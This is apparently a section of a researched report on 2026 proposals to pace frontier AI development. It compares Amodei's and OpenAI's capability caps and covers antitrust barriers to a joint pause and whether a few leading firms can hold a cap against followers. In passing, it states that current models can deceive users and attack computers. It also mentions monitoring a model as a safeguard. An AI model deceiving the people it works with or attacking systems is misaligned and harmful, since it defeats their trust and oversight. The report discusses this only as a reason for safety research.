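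Development continued through the autumn. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models in November, according to Tech Trenches. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases show that a company could agree to pace development without having to stop releasing stronger models. The companies did not necessarily ignore the call, since models released in the autumn may have been in training before September.

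On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined a law for leading American developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones. A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, in effect a capability cap that can rise.

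| | Amodei's proposal | OpenAI's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Main limits | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successor, and capability thresholds for training and use | Successive capability thresholds |
| Measure | Left to a qualified agency | Perplexity, together with other tests |
| Condition for going further | Matching improvements in safety | Proof of adequate safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor the model |
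| Enforcement | American law | Not stated |

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is about as uncertain of the next fragment as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. A measure of text prediction could also miss abilities gained in later training, such as GLM-5.3's.

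Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei wants a law rather than further promises because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. An American law would cover every leading American company, including those that resisted the slowdown. For China, Amodei relies on diplomacy and on controls over chip exports and remote access to data centres. He still calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might then build advanced AI first.

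Anthropic's delay was the clearest sacrifice anyone announced, but outsiders could not easily check it because, as Tech Trenches points out, they had never seen the original date. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because the company also reported a delay in its investor prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The prospectus warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to competitors. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), smaller research projects continued during the delay and would make up for part of it.

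Outside evaluators were supposed to solve this problem, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says companies have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments would face the same conflict between access and secrecy if they let inspectors from rival countries into their laboratories.

### Why the companies cannot simply agree among themselves

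Anthropic and OpenAI acted separately, although each wanted the other to hold back too. An explicit agreement between them might be illegal, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. As Felstead explains, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, but they condemn some kinds without considering any justification. They usually treat agreements between competitors to limit output this way, and a joint pause could look like one, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or sell certain products.

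Arguing that the pause was necessary for safety might not protect a company in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered an engineering association's ban on competitive bidding by its members. The association said that price competition would endanger the public, but the court rejected the argument because antitrust law assumes that competition is beneficial. A court might treat the risk of an AI catastrophe differently, but a company would have to spend years in litigation to find out, and could have to pay three times the damage if it lost.

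Felstead compares several versions of a scheme in which a developer pauses when its model fails a safety test. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk. If the companies sign a contract to pause together, the risk is much higher. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still halt another's work. The features that would make a cap reliable, such as binding commitments, inspection and penalties, are also evidence of an agreement to restrict output.

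By 21 September, an antitrust lawsuit had accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption.

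Officials were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competitors. The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any company with a specific concern and pointed to a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical information about cyber threats. A similar policy could let AI companies warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models, but would not necessarily let them agree on how fast to develop new ones.

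Competition lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle competition law is to a cap. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites David Lawrence, a former Justice Department official, who argues that the law protects such agreements because preventing a catastrophe increases output. It also describes a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner engines, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and paid about a billion dollars in fines. The case is only a partial parallel, because the carmakers' agreement held back a safety improvement, while an AI cap would hold back the product until it was safer.

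A general exemption from competition law would also be risky, because companies could use the meetings where they set a ceiling to fix prices or shut out a new competitor. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. A law that requires every leading developer to stop at a given threshold would avoid most of the conflict with competition law, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. For the same reason, competition law would hardly obstruct a treaty that governments enforce through their own laws, though it remains an obstacle to a private cap.

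### Are a few leaders enough?

One argument that a cap among a few leaders can hold is that the few companies with most of the world's advanced AI chips would keep them during a halt. If a leader has ten times as many chips as a follower and equally good methods, a training run that takes the follower ten months takes the leader one. The leader could start nine months later and still finish at the same time. This advantage lets leaders wait to see whether a follower that has caught up will stop. It shrinks if followers find better methods or if the leaders stop buying chips while followers continue.

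Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger from AI. He argues that slowing AI in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too simple to reveal how dangerous systems behave. Current models can deceive their users and attack computers, so researchers can study these problems directly. Freedom Bunker relays his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. For American companies to halt completely for one to two years without losing their lead, Chinese companies would have to slow to about half their present speed.

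By the same estimate, Anthropic's six-week delay used up between 12% and 23% of the American lead, and a larger share of any lead Anthropic had over its American rivals. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said that holding back the model Mythos from February to June had probably used up much of Anthropic's lead of several months. If the leading American companies all stop together, none of them overtakes another, as would happen if one stopped alone, but they all lose ground to companies abroad.

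Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A calculation shows when this objection holds. Suppose that crossing the ceiling today would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that a year of safety research would reduce the risk to 10%. Suppose too that a less careful outsider would run a 40% risk if it overtook the leaders during that year. If the chance of being overtaken is q, the risk after a year's halt is 10%(1 − q) + 40%q, so the halt reduces the risk only if q is below one-third.

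If the outsider were as careful as the leaders are today, its risk would be 20%, and the halt would reduce the total risk for any q below 100%. The case for a small cap therefore depends on both how careless and how fast the outsider is. Measured gaps mostly show how soon an outsider could catch up with the leaders, so they overstate its chance of overtaking them in the same period. Thezvi thinks Amodei underestimates how long China would need to push the frontier much further on its own, and that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

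The leaders also have to decide whether they could accept outsiders catching up. Japan abandoned the naval limits partly because they fixed its fleet at 60% of the American one. A capability cap can be the same for everyone, so China could accept one and still catch up with the United States. But Amodei combines pacing with tighter export controls to keep the democracies' lead "as large as possible", in the words quoted by The Brussels Times. Those controls may be necessary while China remains outside the cap, but they also give the Chinese government reason to believe that a cap is meant to keep China behind. The American companies would have to give up hope of a permanent lead to persuade it otherwise.
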